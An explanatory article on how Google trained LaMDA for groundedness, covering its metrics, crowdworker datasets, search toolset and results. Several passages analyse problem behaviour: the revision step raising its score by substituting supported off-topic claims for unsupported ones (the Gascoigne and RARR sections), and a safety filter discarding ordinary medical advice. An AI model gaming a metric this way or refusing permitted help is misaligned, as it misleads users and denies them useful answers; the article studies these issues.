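# Grounding and source attribution in LaMDA-style dialogue models

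## What problem was groundedness in LaMDA meant to solve?

LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, is a family of language models that Google built for open-ended conversation. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. These programs write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. Google's researchers therefore trained LaMDA to check its factual claims with a search tool and to give the addresses of web pages that support them. They called their goal "groundedness".

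### LaMDA and its successors

When Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, it acknowledged that language models often struggle to stick to facts and said it wanted responses that were correct as well as compelling. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues' *LaMDA*, published in January 2022, describes models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 1.56 trillion words of text.

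The wider public met LaMDA through Bard, a chatbot that Google announced on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard ran on a smaller, cheaper version of LaMDA, and Google promised that its responses would meet a high bar for "quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". By May 2023, Bard ran entirely on PaLM 2, a newer language model, as Google (2023) told its developer conference. In February 2024, Hsiao (2024) announced in *Bard becomes Gemini* that the chatbot would be renamed Gemini, after the family of models that had replaced PaLM 2.

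### From next-word prediction to confident error

Pre-training means training a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. For LaMDA, Google gathered public dialogues and other public web documents and split them into 2.81 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of about 32,000. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list, based on the preceding tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the text at this stage, and the procedure does not distinguish true sentences from false ones.

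Fine-tuning further trains a pre-trained model's existing parameters on a smaller set of examples that people have chosen, written or labelled for qualities they want in the output. Thoppilan and colleagues report that their human-annotated data amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data. For groundedness, they had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) research LaMDA's statements and rewrite the ones that needed it, then trained the model to imitate the crowdworkers.

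An example from the same paper shows why that second stage is needed. A large language model given the opening sentences of a news article will go on to make confident statements in a brisk journalistic style, because it has learned to predict how news articles continue. But no reporter gathered facts for these statements, and they have no connection to any trustworthy reference.

Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the March 2023 post that opened the chatbot to users, describes a language model as a "prediction engine" and includes one of Bard's mistakes. Asked for easy indoor plants, Bard gave the scientific name of the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. Because the wrong name has the correct genus and looks like botanical Latin, a reader who does not already know the plant cannot tell from the sentence that the name is wrong.

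Some errors of this sort come from the training text, which contains mistakes and outdated information and stops at a fixed date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes. Cleaner text would not be enough, however. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pre-training pushes a model towards false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof connects two tasks, writing valid statements and telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as the training text draws them, and half are errors picked at random. Use the model as the examiner: an item passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

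error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives the items it passes and the true frequency of those items. Both corrections tend to be small, because there are usually far more ways to be wrong than right and because pre-training pulls the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

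Birthdays illustrate the inequality. For people whose birthdays never appear in the training text, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which puts each date just under the threshold. It therefore rejects every item on the test, including the true ones, and gets half the test wrong. Doubling that error rate gives one, so almost every birthday the model writes for these people must be false. Counting directly gives a matching result, since 364 of the 365 dates are wrong for each person.

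Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text repeats them often. Later stages of training reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for, each gave a different wrong answer.

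Thoppilan and colleagues let the model consult outside sources because they doubted it could memorise everything users might ask about. They considered using a bigger model, which can memorise more rare facts, but some facts change, such as the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal or the time in California. Continual retraining might help, but users may ask about any area of human knowledge, and the researchers doubted that the data and model capacity would be sufficient to cover it all. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, describe using outside sources as moving some of the memorisation out of the model.

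### Quality, safety and groundedness

Quality, one of Google's three targets for LaMDA, is the average of three scores from human raters. A response is sensible if it makes sense in context and does not contradict what came earlier. It is specific if it fits this conversation and would not fit most others. "Me too" in reply to "I love Eurovision" is not specific, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is. A response is interesting if raters think it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it is unexpected, witty or insightful. A single score would be easy to exploit. For example, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" gets 70% on sensibleness.

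Safety covers objectives that Google derived from its published AI Principles. These objectives are meant to keep the model from producing violent or gory content, slurs, hateful stereotypes and profanity, among other things.

Neither target tests whether a response is true. Raters for sensibleness will catch an absurdity, but a plausible invention can pass as sensible and specific, and may even be rated interesting because it is unexpected. Groundedness fills that gap by requiring sources for external-world claims, which are checkable statements about the world outside the conversation, such as Julius Caesar's date of birth. Google excluded persona claims, which the model makes on behalf of an invented character, so "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source.

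Suppose a model gives 100 responses. Sixty make claims about the external world, and known sources can support the claims in 45 of these. Ten of the 60 state only well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs, and 33 of the remaining 50 give a source's URL. The paper's three measures then have the following values.

| Measure | Responses counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Those with external-world claims that authoritative external sources can support | All responses with external-world claims | 45/60 = 75% |
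| Informativeness | Those with external-world information that known sources can support | All responses | 45/100 = 45% |
| Citation accuracy | Those that cite the addresses (URLs) of their sources | All responses with explicit external-world claims, except well-known facts | 33/50 = 66% |

Groundedness and informativeness both count responses whose factual claims are supported by sources, but groundedness divides that count by the number of responses that make factual claims, while informativeness divides it by the number of all responses. Small talk like "That's a great idea" therefore lowers informativeness without affecting groundedness, which is a good reason to report both. A model that made factual claims in only 10 of 100 responses, and made only well-supported ones, would score 100% on groundedness and 10% on informativeness.

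Groundedness measures only whether a source supports what the model says. The response need not name the source, and the model need not have consulted it. A sentence that the model reproduces from its pre-training counts as grounded if raters can verify it against a known source, so Google could measure the groundedness of a version of LaMDA that had no search tool.

The name "citation accuracy" is misleading because the measure counts whether a response includes an address, not whether the page there supports the claim. In the example, suppose that sources support all ten well-known facts. Sources then support 35 of the other 50 responses and not the remaining 15. All 15 unsupported responses could be among the 33 that include an address, and citation accuracy would still be 66%. Even a supported claim could link to the wrong page. Google set a stricter standard for its training examples,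 telling crowdworkers to include addresses that "appropriately cite" the sources they had used, but the measure's definition has no such condition.

### Other meanings of "grounding"

The term "grounding" has three meanings. One is grounding in sources, and the LaMDA paper also uses another, "domain grounding", which means giving the model a role through a few opening lines. To make LaMDA play Mount Everest for educational purposes, Thoppilan and colleagues began each conversation with a single greeting in which the mountain introduced itself and invited questions. One reply gave Edmund Hillary's age "when he first reached the top of me" and linked to Wikipedia, combining a fictional speaker with a checkable fact.

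In this experiment, staying in character did little to ensure that a model's claims had sources. Raters found the fine-tuned Everest version in character in 91% of its messages, yet about 30% of its responses contained facts that raters could not attribute to known sources. Given the same greeting, the model with only pre-training stayed in character 85% of the time. Raters judged only 18% of its messages helpful, compared with 65% for the fine-tuned version. A message had to contain correct information to count as helpful.

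In philosophy and cognitive science, "grounding" usually refers to what connects a word to the thing it is about. A child hears "dog" while seeing, stroking and running away from dogs, whereas for a model that learns from text alone, the word appears only alongside other words. Researchers have long disputed whether that can be enough for meaning. Adding a citation does not settle the dispute, because the cited page is also text.

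### Sources and truth

The paper and the blog post both caution that grounding a response in a known source does not guarantee that it is accurate. Thoppilan and colleagues claim only that grounding lets a user, or another computer system, judge the response by "the reliability of its source and its faithful reproduction". A response can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, a page from January 2022 that gives Nadal's age as 35 was correct when it was published, but a model that repeats it faithfully today makes a false statement that still has a source. A true statement can also be ungrounded, if no known source records it.

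Groundedness was meant to give readers sources to check, where a pre-trained model gave them only confident prose. How far it does so depends on whether a reader can trace a statement to a page that supports it, and whether the statement came from that page. A pre-trained model's sentences look like descriptions of the world because the text it imitates is full of descriptions. Once people have corrected such sentences against sources and trained the model on the corrections, there is also a philosophical question about whether its statements have the function of describing the world or still only look like descriptions.

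## How was LaMDA fine-tuned for quality, safety and groundedness?

Google fine-tuned LaMDA in two rounds. In the first, the model learned to rate responses for quality and safety, and to write replies like those that scored well. In the second, it learned to look up its factual claims and rewrite them to match what it found. Crowdworkers supplied four of the five datasets, and the fifth and largest came from the pre-training data. All five are in English. Thoppilan and colleagues report that fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, compared with nearly 58 days on 1,024 chips for pre-training.

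| Data | Size | Where the labels or text came from | What the model learned to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality ratings | 6,400 dialogues | Crowdworkers rated LaMDA's responses | Ratings for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness |
| Safety ratings | 8,000 dialogues, 48K turns | Crowdworkers rated LaMDA's responses | Ratings for safety |
| Selected dialogue | 800K turns | The model's own ratings picked them out of the pre-training data | Replies |
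| Research examples | 4,000 dialogues, 40K turns | Crowdworkers looked up LaMDA's claims and rewrote its responses | Search queries and revised replies |
| Research ratings | 1,000 dialogues, 9K turns | Crowdworkers labelled LaMDA's queries and revisions correct or incorrect | Ratings for queries and revisions |

### What the crowdworkers rated

To collect the quality data, crowdworkers talked to LaMDA about any topic they liked for 14 to 30 turns. Five other crowdworkers then rated whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, in that order, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". A response was considered to have one of these qualities if at least three of the five answered "yes", so "maybe" counted the same as "no". If a rater did not find a response sensible, it automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting for that rater, and if they found it sensible but not specific,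 it counted as not interesting.

Thoppilan and colleagues report 121K turns for this dataset in their text but 61K in their summary table, and they do not explain the difference. Since 61K is about half of 121K, the table may count only LaMDA's turns. The averages fit that reading, because 121K turns is about 19 per dialogue, within the required range of 14 to 30, while 61K is fewer than ten.

The sensibleness rating accounted for factual accuracy only to a limited extent. Google told raters to choose "does not make sense" if anything seemed off, and included "factually wrong" responses among its examples. But raters relied only on common sense, because Google asked for research only for groundedness ratings. A false claim therefore lost its "sensible" label only if most of the five raters noticed the error.

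For the safety data, participants held conversations of five to ten exchanges with a version of LaMDA that had no safety filter. Some conversations were ordinary, some dealt with topics the participant considered sensitive, and in others the participant tried to provoke an unsafe response. Three crowdworkers checked each response against Google's safety objectives, which cover harm, unfair bias and misinformation. The objectives on harm are broad, and rule out medical and financial advice as well as instructions for violence. A response scored 1 if, for every objective, at least two of the three raters said it did not violate that objective, and 0 otherwise. Of the 48,348 responses in the dataset, 41,810 (about 86%) are labeled "safe".

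Because the rule counts votes separately for each objective, a response can pass even when all three raters object to it. If one rater marks it as harmful, another as biased and the third as misinformation, two raters still find no violation of each objective, and the response scores 1. A response can also pass when a sizeable minority of potential raters would object to it. If a third of them would say that it violates a particular objective, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters will pass it on that objective is 20/27, or about 74%.

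Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study patterns of disagreement among their crowdworkers. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) later did so for part of the same data in *DICES Dataset*. They took 350 of the conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA and asked 123 people in the United States to rate the final response in every one, then discarded the work of 19 careless raters. Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. These rates would not hold for ordinary conversations, because the researchers had balanced their sample between safe and unsafe labels. On difficult cases, though, a model that predicted the crowd's verdict perfectly would still let through many responses that Google's experts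 considered unsafe.

### One model that writes and rates

LaMDA uses a single model to write responses and to rate them. Google wrote every training example as one string of tokens, so the model could learn both tasks by predicting the next token. A writing example consists of the conversation so far, a marker that opens the response, and the response. A rating example adds the name of an attribute and a rating. For instance, after the message "What's up?" and the response "not much", one example ends with "sensible" and 1, another with "interesting" and 0, and a third with "unsafe" and 0.

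Training reduces the model's "loss", a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. Google counted the loss only on the response in the writing examples and only on the rating in the rating examples. The model therefore learned to produce responses and ratings, while the users' messages served only as context.

To rate a new response, the system adds the name of an attribute and reads off the probability that the model gives to the desired rating:

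P(desired rating | conversation, response, attribute name)

If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the rating 1 after "sensible", then P(sensible) is 0.9. Using one model to both write and rate responses also saves computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and the response and needs only a few more tokens for each rating.

Fine-tuning trains the model to predict crowdworkers' ratings. P(sensible) estimates whether most raters would call a response sensible, so if raters tend to approve a certain kind of plausible falsehood, the model learns to score such falsehoods highly.

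### Choosing among candidates

LaMDA writes several candidates for each reply. The system discards any candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by the following score:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The user receives the candidate with the highest score. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness three times the weight of the other two qualities because they found that this worked well for all their metrics. A lead of 0.1 in P(sensible) makes up for a deficit of 0.3 in P(interesting). For the model that had only been pre-trained, they had picked the best of 16 candidates by a score based on each candidate's probability and length, rather than on a prediction of how people would judge it.

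Suppose a user writes, "My back hurts. What should I do?" and the model produces two candidates with the following invented probabilities.

| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Keep moving gently and take some ibuprofen. Staying in bed usually makes it worse." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.85 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 4.15 | 0.55 |
| B: "Sorry to hear that! Did you lift something heavy?" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.70 + 0.70 + 0.20 = 3.60 | 0.97 |

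A scores higher than B on quality, 4.15 to 3.60. But Google's safety objectives rule out advice about medical issues and drugs, so the model gives A a low probability of being safe. With a threshold of 0.8, the system removes A before ranking, and the user receives B.

Candidate A is standard advice for ordinary back pain, and the user might have preferred it. The filter still removes it, because the objectives cover the type of content in a response as well as its accuracy. Similarly, in one of the paper's sample conversations, LaMDA gives Ford's current share price but declines to say whether the user should buy.

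### Selecting text for further training

Google also used the ratings to improve the candidate responses that LaMDA generates for ranking. It took 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, scored them with the model's own safety and quality ratings, and kept 800K of them, or 32%. It then trained the model to produce these replies from the conversations that preceded them. Cheng and Thoppilan explain that this raises the proportion of good responses among the candidates.

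The dialogue in the pre-training data came from public forums, so at this stage the model was imitating people talking online, with a preference for the kinds of replies that crowdworkers would probably rate highly. Neither the crowdworkers nor the model checked these 800K turns against sources, and a forum user's confident, engaging but wrong reply could easily be selected. Groundedness still rose after this round, before the model had learned to use a search tool.

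### Researching and rewriting claims

In the second round, the crowdworkers corrected responses instead of grading them. Google had recorded conversations between pairs of crowdworkers and found that they made well-supported claims more often when they could look things up. For example, someone who doesn't know Rafael Nadal's age can easily search for it. Google therefore decided to have the model learn from people looking things up.

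The main dataset for this round consists of 4,000 dialogues with 40K turns, in which crowdworkers steered the conversation towards factual questions. Some crowdworkers talked to LaMDA and corrected it as they went, while others reviewed earlier dialogues turn by turn. When a response contained a claim that needed checking, the crowdworker searched for evidence and could then rewrite the response to include well-sourced claims. If they used material from the open web, they also added the URLs, at the end of the message or as links on particular words.

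Google exempted two kinds of claims from this research. One is claims about a persona, such as the invented speaker's remark about baking three cakes. Crowdworkers marked a response as "good" without researching it if its claims concerned only the persona that LaMDA had improvised. This left the model free to make up a life story. When a user asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, the fine-tuned model told a story about insulting a classmate's hair in first grade and apologised to her by name. The story is literally false because LaMDA never went to school, but nobody could have checked it by looking it up.

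Persona claims and factual claims can be hard to separate. In another sample conversation, a user who asked how long pickling takes received the answer "I ferment them for a few days to a few hours", with a link to a recipe. The sentence needs no source as a description of the persona's own habits, but it also answers the question with a checkable, though muddled, claim about pickles. When raters later measured groundedness, Google told them to treat any response that contained a link as making a factual claim, so this answer would count as one.

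The other exemption is for common knowledge. If three different crowdworkers all said they knew a claim to be true, Google treated it as common knowledge that LaMDA could state without consulting a source. In the rewriting task, a single crowdworker made a similar judgement, deciding whether a response's claims went beyond "simple matters of common sense". The exemption means the model doesn't have to search for obvious facts, such as that horses have four legs. But people can share a misconception. If three crowdworkers all believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, nobody would research the claim, and the model would have no example of anyone correcting it.

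### The toolset

Crowdworkers did their research with three tools: a calculator, a translator and a search system. Each takes a string of text and returns a list of strings. For example, the calculator returns "7856" for "135+7721", and the translator returns "Bonjour" for "hello in French". The search system can answer some questions directly, returning "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35" for a question about Nadal's age, or return short extracts from web pages with their URLs.

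The toolset passes every query to the calculator, the translator and the search tool, so neither the crowdworker nor the model has to choose between them. A tool that can't parse the query returns an empty list. The toolset joins the lists, with the calculator's results first, then the translator's, then the search results. LaMDA later used the same text interface as the crowdworkers, so it could copy their actions directly. A record of a person browsing the web with a mouse would have been much harder for a language model to imitate.

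Only extracts from the open web come with URLs, so a reply based on the calculator's results or the search system's direct answers can be correct and well supported without containing a link.

The tools help only if the model sends them the right query and uses the result properly. In one test, a user asked LaMDA to add 1,736,271 and 284,617,183, and the sum was correct. The user then asked how many of 184,624 apples would remain after giving 18,371 to Ben. LaMDA answered 164,292 instead of 166,253. When the user reworded the question slightly, it replied that six apples would be left and linked to a page on Brainly, a website where students answer each other's homework questions. The reply had the format LaMDA learned from the crowdworkers' examples, a statement followed by a source, but its content was wrong.

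### From draft to revised reply

The model learned to write queries and revise drafts from the crowdworkers' examples. Google wrote no rules about when to search or what to search for. To write a query, the model takes the conversation and its draft reply as input and produces something to look up. To revise a draft, it takes the same input plus the query and one of the results, and produces either a finished reply or another query. The first word of the output is a label that determines whether the text goes to the user or to the toolset. The process repeats until the model produces something for the user or reaches a maximum number of queries.

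In a conversation about Rafael Nadal, for example, the model's draft says, "He is 31 years old right now." The model sends the query "Rafael Nadal's age" to the toolset and receives "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". It then writes, "He is 35 years old right now," changing only the number, as a person correcting the draft would. The model could also have sent another query before replying, such as one about Nadal's favourite song.

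In a longer example from the paper, a user asks what LaMDA thinks of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. The draft praises her work, expresses a preference for her later pieces, and adds that she was one of the artists who inspired the Spanish painter Joan Miró. That last claim is almost certainly false, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

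The model searches for "Miró and Gascoigne" and receives an extract from the National Gallery of Australia's website about how Gascoigne came to art late in life. It sends the same query again and receives the second-ranked extract, from the same page, which says she practised avant-garde ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before she turned to sculpture. The model then replies that her life course is inspiring, asks whether the user knew about her earlier flower arranging, and gives the page's address. It could have made up to four queries, but stopped after two.

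Neither extract mentions Miró, so neither contradicts the claim about him. According to Thoppilan and colleagues, the model replaced the claim because the search results contained no evidence for it. The new statement is supported, but it is about something else. The user does not normally see drafts or queries, and so never learns that the model had written a false claim and dropped it. Both this example and the Nadal one count equally towards groundedness, although the search corrected an error there and led to a change of subject here.

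### How much of the draft survives

*RARR* (Gao, Dai et al., 2022) tested how often LaMDA's revisions change the subject. The study gave LaMDA passages from existing models as if they were its own drafts and had it research and revise them. Human annotators then judged what share of the sentences they could fully attribute to the retrieved evidence, and whether each revision completely preserved the original passage's intent.

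| Passages revised by LaMDA | Attributable before revision | Attributable after revision | Original intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions, written by PaLM | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, written by PaLM | 15.8% | 27.0% | 40.0% |
| Answers in conversations, written by LaMDA | 16.0% | 27.1% | 21.3% |

LaMDA's revisions raised the share of attributable sentences by 11 or 12 percentage points each time, but most no longer made the same point as the original. One passage named the head of a commission on government pay in India and dated its report to 2016 instead of 2015. LaMDA's revision omitted both the name and the date, and described having "heard" about the commission's proposal to raise the minimum salary. Gao and colleagues' system, RARR, which is designed to change as little as possible, preserved the original intent at least 90% of the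 time and raised attribution by 7 to 15 points.

Gao and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to LaMDA, because Google had not trained it to preserve a text. LaMDA also expects a conversation, so for passages that did not come from one, the researchers added a made-up user request, "Tell me something interesting." This request probably encouraged LaMDA to change the subject, but it cannot be the main reason LaMDA failed to preserve the intent of the text, because LaMDA did so least often in the conversational answers, which needed no such request.

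A model can improve its groundedness score by replacing claims it cannot support with ones that are easier to support, because the metric does not penalise the substitution. In small talk about an artist, this may do no harm, since one sourced fact may be as welcome as another. But if someone asks when a report came out, an interesting, well-sourced fact about salaries is a poor answer.

Thoppilan and colleagues at Google had LaMDA write a draft before searching so that they could train it for groundedness without losing the quality and safety gains from the first round of fine-tuning. The existing model writes the draft, which is corrected afterwards. Other researchers had given their models search results before the models wrote anything. A disadvantage of drafting first is that the draft influences what the model searches for. Gao and colleagues found an example in a variant of their own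 system that used whole sentences as search queries. When it checked a statement that California produces more peaches than any other state, it found an article supporting it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article, according to which South Carolina had overtaken California.

### Rating the research

The last dataset consists of 1,000 dialogues with 9,000 turns, in which crowdworkers labelled LaMDA's own attempts at research "correct" or "incorrect". The model learned to predict these labels, and Google used the predictions to rank candidates for the next step, either a query or a reply to the user.

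According to Thoppilan and colleagues' summary of the data, the labels record whether the model executed a query or a revision correctly, so "correct" does not simply mean true. A query is not true or false, only a good or bad way to check a claim. For a revision, the label presumably depends on how well the new reply uses the search results, so a reply that accurately repeats an outdated page could count as correct.

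The training never compared LaMDA's statements with the world directly. The model learned to revise drafts by predicting the wording a crowdworker chose, and its loss fell as its predictions improved, whether or not that wording was true. But the crowdworkers had just read a source and were trying to write something it supported, while the forum users whose replies shaped the drafts may not have checked anything. This difference matters to the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn (2025), who argue in *AI assertion* that fine-tuning for groundedness may give a model's outputs the function of describing the world, which pre-training alone does not give them.

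## How much did the fine-tuning improve groundedness?

Fine-tuning raised the groundedness of the largest LaMDA model from 57.9% to 73.2%, according to results Google published in January 2022. About two-thirds of that gain came in the first round, before the model learned to use a search tool. The second round added many supported claims but removed few unsupported ones.

### How Google tested groundedness

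The test used 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, a public dataset of conversations in which people discuss a topic using short extracts from Wikipedia. The model received the conversation so far and wrote the next reply. Cheng and Thoppilan say the test set was designed to be especially difficult, although it includes questions anyone could look up, such as "Who is Shaun White anyway?"

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists compare 200 replies from the dataset with the extracts provided to the speakers. The linguists found that 62% of the replies contained something the extract did not support, most often an opinion, a feeling or a personal experience. LaMDA was therefore often continuing a chat in which a reply with no factual claims would have been natural.

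Three crowdworkers rated each of LaMDA's replies, and the majority decided. They first judged whether the reply contained any factual claims, answering "yes" if they were unsure. They then used a search tool to check every claim. A reply failed if any claim went against the general consensus in the search results or if a link did not open.

Under their instructions, raters judged whether a response was "factually correct", not just whether sources could support it. In practice, a response counted as grounded if most raters, after searching, believed it was true.

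### Model size and fine-tuning

Thoppilan and colleagues give results for three sizes of model, before any fine-tuning and after both rounds.

| Parameters | Groundedness, pre-trained | Groundedness, fine-tuned | Informativeness, pre-trained | Informativeness, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 45.0% | 53.0% | 29.2% | 41.8% |
| 8 billion | 47.1% | 64.6% | 29.5% | 50.2% |
| 137 billion | 57.9% | 73.2% | 41.3% | 62.3% |

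Without fine-tuning, the largest model scored 12.9 points higher on groundedness than the smallest, which has about one-seventieth as many parameters. Nearly all of that difference is between the 8-billion- and 137-billion-parameter models. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity to memorise uncommon facts.

Fine-tuning made up for a large difference in size. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.6% on groundedness, higher than the pre-trained 137-billion-parameter model at 57.9%. Size still mattered after fine-tuning, because the largest fine-tuned model scored 20 points higher than the smallest, even though all three could use the same search tool. The smallest model was probably worse at writing queries and using the results. It also had less memorised knowledge to draw on when it wrote its drafts.

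The fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model scored 65% on citation accuracy, which measures how often the model gave a web address, not how good its citations were.

### What each round added

For the largest model, Google also published scores from between the two rounds. These scores make it possible to work out how many replies contained claims that failed the check. Since groundedness and informativeness differ only in their denominators,

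share of replies with factual claims = informativeness ÷ groundedness

About 85% of the finished model's replies made a claim (62.3 ÷ 73.2). Subtracting the 62.3% that passed leaves about 23% that made a claim and failed. The same calculation for each stage gives the following numbers per 100 replies.

| 137-billion model | Groundedness | No factual claims | Claims supported | Claims not supported |
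|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 57.9% | 28.7 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| After quality and safety tuning | 67.9% | 25.6 | 50.5 | 23.9 |
| After groundedness tuning | 73.2% | 14.9 | 62.3 | 22.8 |

LaMDA did not raise its groundedness by saying less, since its informativeness rose in both rounds.

The second round of fine-tuning added about 12 supported replies per 100, but the number of unsupported replies fell by only about one, which could easily be chance. Learning to search made LaMDA more informative, but users would have seen false or unverifiable claims about as often as before. These are totals, so the search tool may have corrected some errors while the model introduced others. The rating rules may also explain part of the increase in factual claims, because raters had to count any reply with a link as making a claim, and the second round taught the model to add links.

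The first round raised groundedness by ten points without any searching, which is more surprising. Thoppilan and colleagues note the improvement but do not explain it, so the reasons suggested below are conjecture.

The sensibleness ratings, which counted most when the system ranked candidate replies, depended partly on whether a reply was true. A candidate with an error that ordinary people would notice was therefore less likely to reach the user. Sensibleness rose from 80.2% to 92.8% in this round, on a separate test.

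The safety ratings may also have helped, since the safety objectives rule out some kinds of misinformation, such as claims that contradict medical consensus. Their contribution was probably small, because raters had marked only 1,260 of the 48,348 responses in the safety data as misinformation, and a model is unlikely to produce misinformation of this kind in a conversation about snowboarders or lizards.

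A third possibility is that the first round made the model less likely to add careless details. When a user asked whether the fashion designer Alexander McQueen had done anything noteworthy, the pre-trained model mentioned a line of scarves with a skull pattern and then added that McQueen "was also murdered in February 2010". McQueen died by suicide. A single error like this makes an otherwise acceptable reply fail. The finished model still made some errors of this kind. In the same conversation, it wrongly recommended the film *The Queen* as a showcase for McQueen's designs.

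Choosing among several candidates cannot fully explain the improvement, because the pre-trained model's replies were already the best of 16 by a different score. Google could have tested these ideas by removing one rating at a time from the ranking and measuring groundedness again, but the paper reports no such experiment.

### Comparison with people

Google also had crowdworkers write replies to a random sample of the test conversations. It told them to be grounded and informative, among other things, and to use a search tool wherever they needed one. It also collected replies from crowdworkers who had no search tool. Other crowdworkers rated these replies in the same way as the model's.

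LaMDA was more informative than people who could not search, but this comparison favors LaMDA because it had a search tool. It was far behind people who also had one on both groundedness and informativeness.

Even that comparison may overstate how close LaMDA came to human performance. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that their human baseline may be weak, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write high-quality replies. A careful, well-paid researcher would probably have beaten the model by more.

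### Mount Everest and music recommendations

The main test measured single replies to other people's conversations. Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk directly to LaMDA as it played two roles, Mount Everest and a music recommender. The researchers tested a pre-trained and a fine-tuned version of each role, over 600 turns in total. Three other crowdworkers labelled each reply. A reply was "helpful" if it was correct and useful, and "role-consistent" if it sounded like something the character would say.

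| Role | Helpful, pre-trained | Helpful, fine-tuned | Role-consistent, pre-trained | Role-consistent, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% | 85% | 91% |
| Music recommender | 31% | 57% | 84% | 89% |

If the turns were evenly divided, each version produced about 150 replies. In samples of that size, the differences in helpfulness are much too large to be due to chance, but the differences of five and six points in role consistency could be.

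Better grounding accounts for only part of the gain in helpfulness. When a user asked the pre-trained model, playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, it boasted of being the highest peak on Earth but refused to give its height because the user was "probably not worthy of such information yet". The fine-tuned model answered that it was over 29,000 feet above sea level. The first reply's one factual claim was true, but the reply was unhelpful because it was rude and evasive. Google did not test the model in these roles between the two rounds of fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from learning to search.

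About 30% of the fine-tuned Everest's replies contained unattributable facts, compared with 23% in the main test, perhaps because a character meant to teach states facts more often. Raters marked such replies as unhelpful, so they probably account for most of the 35% rated unhelpful. The music recommender had different problems. About 9% of its replies contained no recommendation, and about 7% contained a broken link.

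### How reliable are the figures?

With 784 replies, the 95% margin of error is a little over three points either way for the finished model's groundedness and about four for the pre-trained model's. The total gain of 15.3 points is well beyond what chance would produce, and so is the first round's ten-point gain. The second round's gain of 5.3 points is only just outside the margin for a difference between two such scores, which is about five points. That round's 11.8-point gain in informativeness is much less likely to be due to chance. These margins account only for chance in the choice of conversations, not for mistakes that raters tended to share.

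Google's raters were not experts. Thoppilan and colleagues did not study disagreement among them and made only limited efforts to compare their ratings with experts'. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made such a comparison for other language models in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They carefully checked a sample of responses themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed some of the factual errors, especially in responses with an assertive tone. If LaMDA's raters also missed errors, its groundedness score of 73.2% is too high.

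However, LaMDA's raters had to search before they answered, and searching helps people judge accuracy. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people a mixture of true and false answers from language models. People who received search results or ran their own searches rated the false answers as less accurate than people without search results did. Those who ran their own searches also rated the true answers as more accurate.

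Even specialists often misjudge harder claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports in their own fields and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The researchers judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence from AI systems whose verdicts differed from the existing labels.

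Experts also miss smaller errors. In *NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI news reporting, fact-checkers rechecked more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was open to real doubt. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

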